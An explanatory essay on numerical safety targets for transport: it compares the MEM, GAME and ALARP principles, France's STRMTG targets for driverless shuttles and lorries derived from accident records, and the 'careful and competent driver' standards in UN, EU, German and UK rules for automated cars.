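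The invented metro's old line killed ten people in ten years, so each of its 200,000 regular passengers had a yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶. For MEM, Junietz and colleagues use newer mortality tables to calculate a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, instead of the usual 10⁻⁵. For ALARP, they quote another source that treats risks above about 10⁻⁴ a year, roughly that of dying on the road, as unacceptable, and risks below about 10⁻⁷, roughly that of being struck by lightning, as needing no further reduction. The table applies the commuter's 220 hours, 50 hazards and one-in-ten chance of death to each limit.

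| Rule | Yearly limit for one passenger | Tolerable rate per hazard, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper boundary | 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| MEM, usual figure | 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| GAME, old metro as reference | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| MEM, newer mortality tables | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ALARP, lower boundary | 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

GAME and both versions of MEM lead to safety integrity level 4, because each level covers a factor of ten. For this metro, the estimate of p would affect the designer's work more than the choice between these rules. ALARP gives a thousandfold range, and the city would have to choose a point within it by comparing costs and benefits.

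Junietz and colleagues made a similar comparison for motorway traffic and found that the three principles gave comparable and consistent results, though over a relatively broad range. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it could easily disappear. If the old metro were very dangerous, the limit in the GAME row would be far above the others.

### A death rate from the 1980s

The usual yearly limit of 10⁻⁵ looks generous now that child mortality has fallen. If the minimum death rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a system that adds 10⁻⁵ raises the death rate of the safest age group by a fifth instead of a twentieth. Keeping the increase to a twentieth lowers the limit to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The hypothetical driverless metro, with its yearly risk of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, meets the old limit but not the new one. Platform screen doors that prevented six of its nine expected deaths would reduce the risk to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which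 is below the new limit.

It is less clear whether the limit should follow the mortality tables. Junietz and colleagues expect total mortality to keep falling, and think people may accept less risk as a result. Someone who grows up in a safer world may reasonably expect safer trains. But if MEM counts all deaths, a new treatment for childhood leukaemia would require better brakes on trams, and an epidemic among children would permit worse ones, though neither has anything to do with trams. A limit based only on technical deaths would avoid this problem, but it would depend on how officials classify causes of death.

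The same difficulty arises between countries. Suppose the lowest death rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ in a rich country and 10⁻³ in a poor one. MEM would allow a new metro to add 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the first and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the second, so the same train could be acceptable in the poor country but too dangerous in the rich one. A poor country might have good reasons to spend less on train safety, for instance if clinics would save more lives for the same money, but MEM's limit does not depend on costs or alternatives.

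EN 50126 avoids both problems by using one fixed figure for developed countries. However, its link to existing risk is then only historical, and 10⁻⁵ needs its own justification.

Other limits offer mixed support for the MEM limit. According to Berg, the general upper limit in Europe for people living near existing hazardous installations was 10⁻⁵ a year, but the Czech Republic and the Netherlands set 10⁻⁶ for new ones. The British limit was higher, at 10⁻⁴, although operators there also had to apply ALARP. A somewhat higher limit is defensible for passengers because they benefit from the journey, while people living near a chemical plant may get nothing from it.

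Studies of what people accept suggest a stricter limit. As Junietz and colleagues report, Fritzsche found that people accept a yearly risk of death of about 10⁻⁵ at work, 10⁻⁶ for involuntary risks such as a train crash, and 10⁻⁷ for major technologies such as nuclear power. The usual MEM figure therefore sets a train passenger's limit at the level accepted for a dangerous job. The newer figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ is closer to the level for involuntary risks, and Junietz and colleagues consider the match very good. They also caution that the public may still reject a product whose risk is acceptable in this sense.

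### The number twenty

The number of technical systems a person encounters can't be counted exactly, because it depends on where one system ends and another begins. A commuter might count the metro as one system, or count the trains, signalling, escalators and platform doors separately. If the city gave each of the four its own allowance of 10⁻⁵, the same journey could carry four times the risk allowed if the metro counted as one system. The rule therefore works only if someone other than the builder decides what counts as one system.

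Even a rough allowance for other systems is better than none. The Dutch limit for hazardous plants, as Berg describes it, applies to each plant separately, so a family living beside five plants could face five times the limit. MEM is based on the idea that people face many risks, and its factor of twenty allows for most of them. A factor of ten or forty would have been equally easy to defend, but would have made the limit twice as lenient or twice as strict, respectively.

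### Benefits and the number of people exposed

MEM ignores a system's benefits, so it sets the same limit for a fairground ride as for an ambulance helicopter that may save its passenger's life. Berg objects to rigid numerical criteria in general because they don't properly account for the benefits against which people judge a risk. Liggesmeyer's slides on embedded systems, *Qualität Eingebetteter Systeme*, list benefit among the factors that determine which risks are acceptable, along with how many people are in danger, who they are and how much control they have.

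A new system can also fail MEM even though it is safer than the one it would replace. If an old metro exposes each passenger to a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year and its replacement would reduce this to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the replacement still fails, and passengers would keep the old line and its higher risk. GAME handles this case better because its comparison includes what people would otherwise use. A city that relies on MEM needs some exception for such replacements, or at least a deadline for improving the old line.

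The limit is also the same for any number of users. At 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, it allows two deaths a year on a line with 200,000 regular passengers and 200 on a national network with 20 million. Differential risk aversion does not correct this, because it adjusts the limit only for the number of deaths in a single accident, so 200 separate deaths at platform edges would leave the limit unchanged.

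The gap is widest for structures that each person uses only briefly. Sykora et al. assume that people spend little time on or under railway structures and conclude that limits on group risk matter more there than limits for individuals. A commuter who crosses a bridge twice on each of 220 working days, for ten seconds each time, spends about 1.2 hours a year on it. If the bridge were equally likely to collapse at any moment and killed only those on it, it could collapse about once every 14 years and still keep this commuter's annual risk of death at 10⁻⁵. No railway would accept such a bridge, so although MEM can limit the risk to a passenger, a railway also needs a limit on collective risk.

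Defenders can fairly reply that totals have the opposite weakness, because a project can reduce expected deaths across a city while leaving a few people in serious danger. A limit on individual risk prevents this only if engineers apply it to the most exposed people. The invented metro's 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ is an average over regular passengers, so someone who rides three times as much as the average would face 13.5 × 10⁻⁶, above the usual limit. The Norwegian offshore standard that Berg cites requires separate criteria for areas or groups of staff, because an average for the whole platform is not enough.

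Whether flying meets the MEM limit depends on whose risk is measured. Junietz and colleagues report about one fatal accident per ten million flights. If everyone aboard dies in such an accident, a passenger who takes two flights a year has a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, far below the limit. A cabin crew member who works 400 flights a year has a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the limit. Regulators might accept a higher risk for paid staff than for passengers, but they would have to justify the difference on grounds other than MEM.

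The other main defence of MEM is that it works without a predecessor. Aviation data presented by Junietz and colleagues suggest that this can matter even when a predecessor exists. Each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate than the state of the art when it was introduced, but the lowest rate after five to ten years. A strict comparison with the previous generation in those first years would have counted against every new generation. At ten times the current accident rate, the passenger with two flights a year would still face an annual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶, within both versions of the MEM limit.

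An absolute limit can leave room for a new technology to improve in service. But to apply either rule properly, regulators would have had to know the early accident rate in advance, and Junietz and colleagues argue that some of a new system's faults can be discovered only in use. Although MEM does not require an old system for comparison, it still depends on a credible estimate of how often the new one will cause deaths.

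## Driverless shuttles and lorries in France: the rule with numbers

France has set a numerical GAME target for driverless road vehicles. A project that uses the state's reference figures for ordinary roads must design for at most one fatal accident per 790 million km, a fifth of the rate in French accident records. STRMTG, the technical service that also writes the tram guides, derives this target from accidents involving human drivers, so engineers can apply a comparative rule to a vehicle that has no driverless predecessor.

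The rules cover only organised services. French law has allowed vehicles with no driver on board to carry passengers since 1 September 2022, but fully automated ones may run only within an "automated road transport system", according to STRMTG's *Automated road transport systems*. This consists of the vehicles, equipment for safety or remote intervention, a predefined route or area, and rules for operation and maintenance. Trams stay under *Décret n° 2017-440*, which excludes systems without mechanical guidance wherever they run on roads open to general traffic. France extended the automated-system rules to road freight in November 2024, according to the French carmakers' association, CCFA (2026). Driverless lorries still may not carry dangerous goods.

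### GAME without a comparable system

Article R. 3152-2 of the transport code repeats most of the tram decree's wording, but adds that projects must consider the traffic conditions reasonably foreseeable on the route. Unlike a tram, which has its own rails, a shuttle has to deal with anything else in its lane.

If a project establishes that no comparable system exists, the article allows it to set the safety level through a specific safety study that follows the state of the art. Article R. 3251-1 extends all of this to freight.

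For now, this exception probably matters more than the general rule, because the earliest projects have hardly any reference systems to choose from. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025), the application guide for driverless road systems, sets much the same tests for a reference system as the tram guide, including two years of service. But the reference must itself be an automated road system, so a city cannot use its existing bus line as the reference for a driverless one. This requirement may not apply to components that different kinds of transport share.

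Without a reference or an applicable standard, engineers must analyse every hazard in detail. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) covers this analysis. Engineers work backwards from each possible accident to its causes, and forwards from each function to the consequences if it goes wrong. They may borrow a standard from another field if it covers a hazard completely. Standing passengers can fall when a shuttle brakes hard, as in a tram, so a tram braking standard may be enough. However, borrowed standards can conflict, since a braking limit that keeps passengers on their feet may be too low to prevent a collision.

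If no single standard covers the hazard, engineers need to set their own target, which they can derive from the safety of existing transport. STRMTG reads the law as requiring a comparison of safety levels, not necessarily of the systems themselves. Engineers can therefore use the accident record of driven buses to decide how safe a shuttle should be, even though a driven bus cannot show whether the shuttle's sensors are good enough.

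### From accident records to a target

The records come from police reports on accidents that killed or injured someone between 2015 and 2019. For roads, STRMTG counts vehicles of all types. For urban public transport, it counts accidents on the networks of the Paris region and 52 other urban authorities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The table gives accidents per billion km, before and after STRMTG's corrections.

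| Reference | Fatal, recorded | Non-fatal, recorded | Under-reporting factor | Fatal, target | Non-fatal, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 | 38.9 | 2.9 | 0.38 | 22.6 |
| National roads | 7.92 | 91.8 | 3.4 | 1.58 | 62.4 |
| Other roads | 6.31 | 107 | 3.4 | 1.26 | 72.8 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 577 | 1 | 5.68 | 115 |

The under-reporting factor applies only to non-fatal accidents, many of which are never reported to the police. It comes from comparing police files with a register of casualties in the Rhône area. The correction makes the target more lenient. This is fair because an operator will probably record every injury in its shuttles, so a comparison with incomplete police files would make the shuttles look more dangerous than they are.

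STRMTG then multiplies every rate by 0.2 because it says the standard should be a careful and competent driver instead of an average one, and because the EU aims to reduce road accidents.

"Other roads" are the metropolitan, departmental and municipal roads where most town shuttles would run. Their recorded fatal accident rate is 6.31 × 10⁻⁹ per km. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 1.26 × 10⁻⁹, or one fatal accident per 790 million km. For non-fatal accidents, 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ × 3.4 × 0.2 gives 7.3 × 10⁻⁸, or one per 13.7 million km.

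"At least equivalent" here means five times better than the recorded average. A shuttle with three fatal accidents per billion km would miss the target even though it would be twice as safe as average traffic on other roads, and its passengers might then travel with more dangerous human drivers instead. The best argument for a strict target is that nobody can measure such a low rate before the service opens. If engineers estimate 1.26 accidents per billion km and the true figure is three times as high, the shuttle is still safer than average traffic. STRMTG also wants a margin because these systems are new and the public is sensitive to any accident involving them.

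The exact value of 0.2 is harder to defend, because STRMTG does not say how much each of its two reasons contributes. If the EU's goals accounted for a halving of accidents, the careful driver would have 60% fewer accidents than the average one. STRMTG also applies the same factor to all traffic. Bus drivers are professionals, so their average record is probably closer to a careful driver's than that of other drivers, some of whom are drunk or inexperienced. A fivefold improvement on bus drivers' record may therefore be harder to achieve.

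The baseline will also become outdated. If human-driven traffic becomes 20% safer than it was in 2015–2019, the same target will be only four times better than the new average. The guides are not binding, so a project does not have to keep these figures. A designer may use other accident data that are recognised, statistically representative and better suited to the service.

### Which traffic to compare with

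One could plausibly compare a town shuttle with traffic on other roads or with urban public transport. The public transport target allows 4.5 times as many fatal accidents per km. For a fleet of 100 shuttles that each drive 50,000 km a year, the target for other roads allows one fatal accident in about 158 years, and the public transport target allows one in about 35 years. The gap is smaller for non-fatal accidents, at a factor of 1.6 after the corrections.

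Buses spend much of their time among pedestrians and cyclists, which may explain part of the difference. The way accidents are counted probably explains another part. If two cars each drive 1,000 km and collide once, the road has had one accident in 2,000 km, but each car has had one in 1,000 km. The road figures appear to divide accidents by the distance all vehicles drove, whereas the public transport figures use only the distance public transport drove, so a collision between a bus and a car counts in full against the bus. The target limits how often a shuttle may be involved in a collision, so the road figures are somewhat stricter than they look.

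Designers may combine references to fit a route. If a shuttle covers 80% of its distance on other roads and 20% on a motorway, its target is about 1.1 fatal accidents per billion km. There is no separate reference for lorries, so a driverless lorry on a motorway would start from the rate for all vehicles there, unless its designer justified figures specific to lorries. Lorries tend to do more harm in a collision than cars. The approved body that assesses the project also assesses the target, so a designer cannot simply pick the most lenient one.

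Each target is an average over all the places and conditions in which the system runs, so a shuttle could meet it and still be dangerous at one junction. STRMTG requires such dangers to be dealt with separately, for example by changing the junction or by not running the shuttle in bad weather.

### From the target to a red light

The target covers accidents from every cause, but some causes don't suit a calculation. STRMTG therefore subtracts the share of accidents due to mechanical defects, staff mistakes, and outside events that even a careful driver could not reasonably avoid, such as a car running into a shuttle waiting at a red light. Experts estimate this share at first, and the operator checks it once the service is running. Design rules, inspections and procedures have to cover the subtracted accidents.

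This step weakens the claim that the shuttle will be five times safer. Suppose that human drivers have 100 accidents in some kind of traffic, 30 of them unavoidable. The overall target is 20, and subtracting 30% of that leaves 14 for the shuttle's electronics. But a computer driver would not eliminate the 30 unavoidable accidents. If they all still happened, the shuttle could meet its electronic target and have 44 accidents, not 20. Better lights and crash protection would help, though STRMTG expects them to work only within limits. The target is therefore better understood as a design requirement than as a forecast of accidents.

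Engineers then share out what remains among the dangerous situations they have identified:

Σ (TFRᵢ × FRRᵢ) ≤ OGS

OGS is the overall safety target. TFRᵢ is the rate at which dangerous situation i may occur, and FRRᵢ is the probability that it leads to an accident. This probability is the product of how often the circumstances needed for an accident are present and how often the people involved fail to avoid it. The calculation resembles the one for MEM, except that it starts from accidents per vehicle instead of one person's risk of death.

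In STRMTG's example, a shuttle travelling at up to 30 km/h runs a red light at a junction while a car crosses at up to 50 km/h. The target is an illustrative 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour. At an average speed of 20 km/h, the target for other roads would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A car is crossing between 1% and 10% of the time, so STRMTG uses the higher figure, 0.1, for the circumstances. The car's driver could hardly avoid a shuttle that suddenly appears, so STRMTG uses 1 for the probability of failing to avoid the collision. The shuttle may therefore run a red light at most 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 1) = 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in 10 million hours.

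That limit would use up the whole target. If ten equally dangerous situations shared the target, the shuttle could run a red light at most once in 100 million hours.

The lack of a driver also makes the limit stricter. If somebody on board could prevent nine out of ten of these collisions, the second number would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the equipment would be allowed to make the mistake ten times as often.

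The engineers next divide the red-light limit among the functions involved, such as detecting the signal, communicating with it, deciding to stop and braking. For each function, they separate failures, where something stops working, from functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. An example of an insufficiency is software that mistakes one kind of object for another.

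A lasting flaw of this kind needs a stricter limit. A sensor that fails for a moment may do so when no car is crossing, but a camera that always misreads the signal in low sun will eventually do so as a car comes through. STRMTG therefore replaces the 0.1 with 1 for dangers that are not limited in time, which lowers the red-light limit to 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The arithmetic is least secure for software faults and functional insufficiencies. Engineers can estimate how often electronic parts fail at random, but for these other problems they have to rely on development rules, analysis and tests. STRMTG says it speaks of a "rate" of insufficiency only for convenience. A shuttle's safety depends heavily on whether it interprets the street correctly, so deciding whether it meets a precise target drawn from accident records requires judging whether the testing was good enough.

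### Hazards without a number

When a hazard has too few usable records for a numerical target, engineers place it in a risk matrix according to how severe the accident could be, how often the circumstances arise and whether anyone could avoid it. The result is "acceptable", "tolerable" or "unacceptable".

One of STRMTG's examples is a burning vehicle at the roadside that explodes as a shuttle drives round it. Most shuttles would encounter this less than once a year, but it could be fatal, and the passengers could do nothing about it. In STRMTG's sample matrix, that combination is unacceptable. The shuttle would have to detect the fire and stop, and its passengers would need an emergency exit.

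A project may accept a "tolerable" risk only as an exception, if further measures would threaten the system's existence. This is stricter than ALARP's test of gross disproportion. STRMTG wants the matrix to be consistent with the numerical targets, but engineers choose the categories largely by judgement, so the comparison with human drivers is now indirect.

Both guides leave out cyberattacks and public security problems such as vandalism and suspicious packages. Engineers must still consider foreseeable malicious acts that operators have already seen from passengers on public transport, such as stepping in front of a vehicle on purpose, hanging on to the outside or setting fire to a seat.

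Projects must address cybersecurity in a separate part of the safety case, for which STRMTG has a dedicated guide, but they do not have to show that the risk of an attack is equivalent to an existing risk. That comparison would be difficult because an attacker who took control of a fleet could make every shuttle crash at once, and the records of human-driven traffic contain nothing comparable. STRMTG does require a remote command that stops all vehicles in the system, and mentions a cyberattack as one occasion for using it.

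Leaving attacks out of the calculation is reasonable, since an invented rate would only make the total look more complete than it is. But it means that a finding that a driverless system is "globally at least equivalent" covers accidents and some foreseeable misbehaviour, not resistance to attack.

### "Globally" on roads and on rails

Like the tram rule, the road rule bans counting lives saved by modal shift, but it otherwise leaves more room for trade-offs. Under STRMTG's application guide, a project may compensate for a weakness in one part of the system with a gain in another, or make it acceptable through an operating or maintenance measure. If safety falls short for one kind of accident, the project may also balance several kinds against each other, taking account of how acceptable each is to society. The current tram guide has dropped that option. It also bans offsetting collective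 accidents, and the road guide has no such ban.

Vehicle size may explain the difference. A collision between trams can injure far more people than an eight-seat shuttle can carry. But the road rules also cover full-size buses and lorries, and this explanation is weaker for them.

The numerical road targets do not give extra weight to large accidents either. STRMTG counts fatal accidents, not deaths, so a crash that kills eight passengers counts the same towards the target as one that kills a single pedestrian. It also estimates risk for one vehicle, regardless of fleet size.

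If an accident could probably kill more than ten people, STRMTG keeps the same target but requires the project to carry out a specific analysis, which may lead to extra measures on the road or in operation. These cases include large buses at railway level crossings and heavy lorries in tunnels longer than 300 metres. They also include any vehicle that could hit a tram at more than 15 km/h where two tram tracks cross the road, because the tram might derail into an oncoming one. The MEM annex's risk-aversion curve would lower the permitted rate in such cases. Under the French approach, the project looks for a practical remedy instead, such as a different road layout. This is more useful to a designer but makes it harder to tell how much safer the result is.

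### Services by the end of 2026

Several driverless services were carrying passengers in France by December 2026. *Renault fait rouler ses premiers minibus autonomes électriques en France* (Ficca, 2026) reports that two electric minibuses took their first passengers in Châteauroux on 2 December. *Self-driving buses to arrive in France in next six months* (The Connexion, 2026) had described the plan as a 2.5 km route with eight-passenger vehicles, starting in September. *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (Caradisiac, 2026) reports that two minibuses on the A10 motorway south of Paris had covered 40,000 km in the six months since March. *WeRide makes first European fully driverless commercial Robobus deployment* (Highways News) describes another service, between a business park and the high-speed railway station near Valence.

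A service that carries passengers may not have been through the full GAME procedure, because France has also allowed trials. Kapela (2026), in *Véhicule autonome*, reports that after a transport ministry conference in October 2026, the aim was to turn eight years of trials into commercial services. Approvals under Article R. 3152-2 are therefore likely to be few and recent, and it is unclear which of these services have one.

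The number of reference systems depends on those approvals. If the Châteauroux service has approval and keeps a good record, it could serve as a reference from December 2028. Kapela (2026) reports in *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome* that the Paris region's transport authority plans to open an on-demand service at Paris-Saclay in 2028 and to run more than 100 shuttles by 2030. The first of these shuttles may come too early to use Châteauroux as a reference, but later ones could.

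From then on, designers could compare new shuttles with older shuttles instead of with human drivers, but a good record over two years would be weak evidence of safety. At their present pace, the A10 minibuses would cover 160,000 km in that time, whereas the motorway target is one fatal accident per 2.6 billion km. Even minibuses ten times as dangerous as average motorway traffic would almost certainly have no fatal accident over that distance. Much would therefore depend on how operators handle other safety events. STRMTG's *Traitement des événements intéressant la sécurité des STRA* (2026) explains the requirements for handling them.

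## Which human driver must an automated car match?

Laws and UN rules require automated cars to be at least as safe as a human driver, but the kind of driver they mean has changed. In 2017 a German ethics commission compared automated driving with human driving in general, which presumably includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Most later rules use a careful and competent driver as the standard instead. France allowed for that driver in its factor of 0.2 for shuttles and lorries. The other rules give no crash rate, so manufacturers largely have to propose their own.

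### Positive risk balance

The commission, which worked for Germany's transport ministry, said that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted by Junietz and colleagues). Engineers call this a positive risk balance. If human drivers killed 100 people and automated cars killed 99 over the same distance, the balance would be positive. GAME is slightly less strict, because 100 deaths would also meet it.

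Both tests add up harm, but specialists differ on which harms to count and which human-driven vehicles to compare with. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, write that people usually state the balance as a lower death rate than that of otherwise comparable human-driven vehicles. They would also count injuries and perhaps property damage. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, compare the automated car with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, which is a harder standard to meet than the average car on the road.

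### The careful driver in law

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can hand control back to a human driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares these rules with German and British law.

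| Rule | Reference driver | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Human driving in general | Total harm |
| UN Regulation 157 | Competent and careful driver | Overall risk, and foreseeable collisions that such a driver could prevent |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Competent and careful driver | Overall risk under the conditions the system is designed for |
| German approval regulation, 2022 | Local traffic in one clause, human-driven vehicles in another | Risk to life in the operating area, and results in test cases |
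| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers | General level of safety, with a separate test for breaking traffic law |
| UN global rules, 2026 | Competent and careful driver | General level of safety, and behaviour in traffic |

The word "overall" in the UN and EU definitions works much like "globally" in GAME, since less danger in one situation could offset more in another. Regulation 157 limits such offsetting by also forbidding collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To apply that test, engineers need to know what a careful driver could have prevented. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes a mathematical model of such a driver that Japan proposed and the regulation includes.

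Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h when another car cuts in ahead at 54 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. Suppose also that the model driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 metres before braking starts and by about 7 metres during braking, or about 17 metres in total. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the model driver avoids a collision, so the automated car must avoid it too. At 15 metres the model driver would crash, so the regulation would not require the automated car to avoid a crash.

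A different driver model would set a different standard, and the European Commission's research centre has proposed one that doesn't rely on very sharp or frequent braking. Researchers have also tried to measure competent driving directly. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a study in which expert assessors judged how well people drove, but so far it covers only how drivers keep their distance from the car ahead on a motorway. Extending it to other situations and to Europe's different driving cultures would take far more work.

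A car could pass the test for every situation tried and still be more dangerous overall, for instance if it hits stationary lorries and nobody tested that. Engineers can connect the two kinds of test by adding up the expected harm from every situation, much as the French guides do with a shuttle's dangerous situations, but the sum leaves out harm from any situation they haven't listed.

Nolte and colleagues found that none of the rules they reviewed clearly defines safety or risk. The UN and EU texts define only which risks are unreasonable. Regulation 157 also does not require the comparison to cover the same driving conditions, although the EU regulation does. In France, ordinary roads have more than three times as many fatal accidents per km as motorways, so an automated car could be twice as dangerous as the motorway traffic around it and still look safe when compared with traffic on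 ordinary roads.

German law is the least consistent. One clause of the approval regulation allows no danger to life and limb, another accepts the general risk typical of local traffic, and the test cases must show that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles. A car exactly as safe as local traffic would satisfy only the second requirement. The British Act avoids such contradictions by leaving the details to safety principles that a minister must set. Nolte and colleagues knew of no regulations implementing the Act when they wrote.

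The EU leaves the figures to manufacturers, who must define the criteria for judging the remaining risk (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Management Core*). An authority still reviews the result, but has no official crash rate for careful drivers against which to compare it.

### The UN rules of 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, each under a different treaty. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one version falls under a 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China, and is a template that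 each country may choose to adopt.

The binding version is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that this version would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. That many objections seem unlikely, since more than half of the 62 members took part in the June vote and all who took part supported it, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

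According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, the draft template requires automated cars to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance supported ratification but complained that the draft neither defined this baseline nor explained how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, also called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. The carmakers want measurable tests for particular scenarios, while Consumer Reports also wants someone independent to assess manufacturers' claims.

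Draft guidance for the rules deliberately leaves the question open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may use a reference driver, an approach based on the car's behaviour, or both, and authorities should not presume that either method is better. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same regulation while comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

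The draft also included an absolute rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions. Even careful drivers occasionally cause collisions, so the rule, read literally, would be stricter than the general comparison. The Alliance objected that no driving system can overcome every blocked sensor or stop in a shorter distance than physics allows.

### Four reference drivers

Suppose that sober, attentive drivers have one crash per million km and that drunk or distracted drivers have ten. If the second group does 5% of the driving, the average is 1.45 crashes per million km. An automated car that has 1.3 crashes per million km would crash about 10% less often than average but 30% more often than a sober, attentive driver.

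These figures are invented because the real ones are hard to obtain. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but calculating a crash rate also requires the total distance drunk drivers covered, including trips that ended safely, which researchers can only estimate. Still, the assumptions suggest that removing drunk and distracted drivers from the average has a limited effect. They would have to do about 44% of all driving for attentive drivers to have a fifth of the average crash rate, as in the French factor.

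A robotaxi replaces a taxi driver, so the natural reference is a professional driver. However, records of professional drivers do not always give a stricter target. The French target based on public transport is more lenient than the one for ordinary roads, for reasons that probably have little to do with bus drivers' skill. A regulator who wants to compare driving ability has to find professionals who drive similar vehicles on similar streets.

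The age of the car matters too, because an automated car is usually new and may have better emergency brakes and crash protection than the average car. Suppose that attentive people driving new cars have 0.8 crashes per million km. An automated car with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than an attentive driver in an average car, but less safe than the same driver in the same new car. Comparing it with the whole fleet would attribute the effect of better brakes to the software.

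Some automated cars already seem much safer than an average driver. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) cites 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo. That reduction would beat every reference in this invented example.

The number of lives an automated car saves depends on which driver it replaces. A service that mostly takes people home from bars might prevent deaths even if its cars drove worse than a sober person. But regulators cannot easily know in advance who will use a car, so it is more practical to compare every car with the same careful driver. This standard also has a basis in principle, because the law requires human drivers to be sober and attentive and does not allow them to drive only as well as an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

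### The cost of waiting

A demanding standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps useful cars off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* in 2017. As Junietz and colleagues describe the argument, developers learn from the distance their cars drive in service, so an earlier launch lets them improve the cars sooner. According to Koopman and Wagner, Kalra and Groves treated the cars' safety at launch as known and explored uncertainty about how much the cars would improve afterwards.

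In a hypothetical example, automated cars take over traffic in which human drivers would kill 300 people a year. If the cars launch now, they are 10% safer than human drivers for five years and then, thanks to experience on the road, 50% safer. Over 15 years they prevent 5 × 30 + 10 × 150 = 1,650 deaths. If developers instead wait ten years and launch cars that are 80% safer, the cars prevent 240 deaths a year for the last five years, or 1,200 in total, so 450 more people die than if the cars had launched now.

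If the early cars never improved beyond 50%, the later ones would make up the difference after another five years. But developers with a large fleet on the road would probably keep improving it, so this reply is fairly weak.

A better reply is that nobody knows at launch how safe the cars are. If the early cars were 30% more dangerous than human drivers for the first five years, they would cause 450 extra deaths. Even with the later improvement, the early launch would prevent only 1,050 deaths over 15 years, fewer than waiting would. Koopman and Wagner's paper is about this uncertainty.

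Regulators can limit the harm from an early launch by starting with few cars. Junietz and colleagues note that the poor early record of new airliners hardly affected aviation's overall record, because few of them were flying. They suggest selling only a small number of automated cars at first and monitoring them closely. The case for an early launch is much stronger with these limits than without them.

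### Limits for users, passers-by and society

Junietz and colleagues derive separate limits for three groups, using German motorways as their example. Users benefit from the car, so their limit is the present risk plus the newer MEM allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year. For someone who drives 4,000 km a year on motorways, that allowance adds 0.625 per billion km to a present rate of about 1.53, giving a limit of 2.15 fatal accidents per billion km. The car could therefore be about 40% more dangerous for its users than ordinary motorway driving.

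Passers-by, including people in other cars, gain no direct benefit from automated cars. For each passer-by, the paper limits the new risk from causes such as software failures and cyberattacks to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. As the number of automated cars grows, each person meets more of them, so each car has to be safer.

For society as a whole, the paper starts from the downward trend in fatal accidents and the usual variation around it, which is about 23 a year on German motorways. In the early years automated cars may add up to that much. Once they make up all traffic, their rate must be three times that variation below what human drivers would have achieved:

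limit = human rate + σ × (1 − μ)/μ − 3σ

Here μ is the automated share of traffic and σ is the variation, 0.094 fatal accidents per billion km. The table applies these formulas to several market shares, assuming for simplicity that the human rate stays at 1.53. All figures are fatal accidents per billion km.

| Automated share | Users | Passers-by, new risks | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.15 | 6.25 | 10.5 |
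| 10% | 2.15 | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| 25% | 2.15 | 0.25 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 100% | 2.15 | No passers-by left | 1.24 |

At a 1% share, society's limit alone would allow automated cars to be about seven times as dangerous as human drivers, because so few cars would hardly change the national total, but the users' limit prevents this. Society's limit requires automated cars to match human drivers at a 25% share and to be almost a fifth safer once they have replaced human drivers. This is far less than the fivefold improvement in the French target.

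The limit for passers-by is the strictest at every share from 10% up to the point where no passers-by are left, but it leaves out any benefit they get from safer traffic. Junietz and colleagues omit this benefit because they expect other road users to acknowledge it only when the difference in accident statistics is undeniable. That may be a good prediction of public opinion, but it is a weaker reason for setting a limit, because a pedestrian who is less likely to be run over is safer whether or not they believe it.

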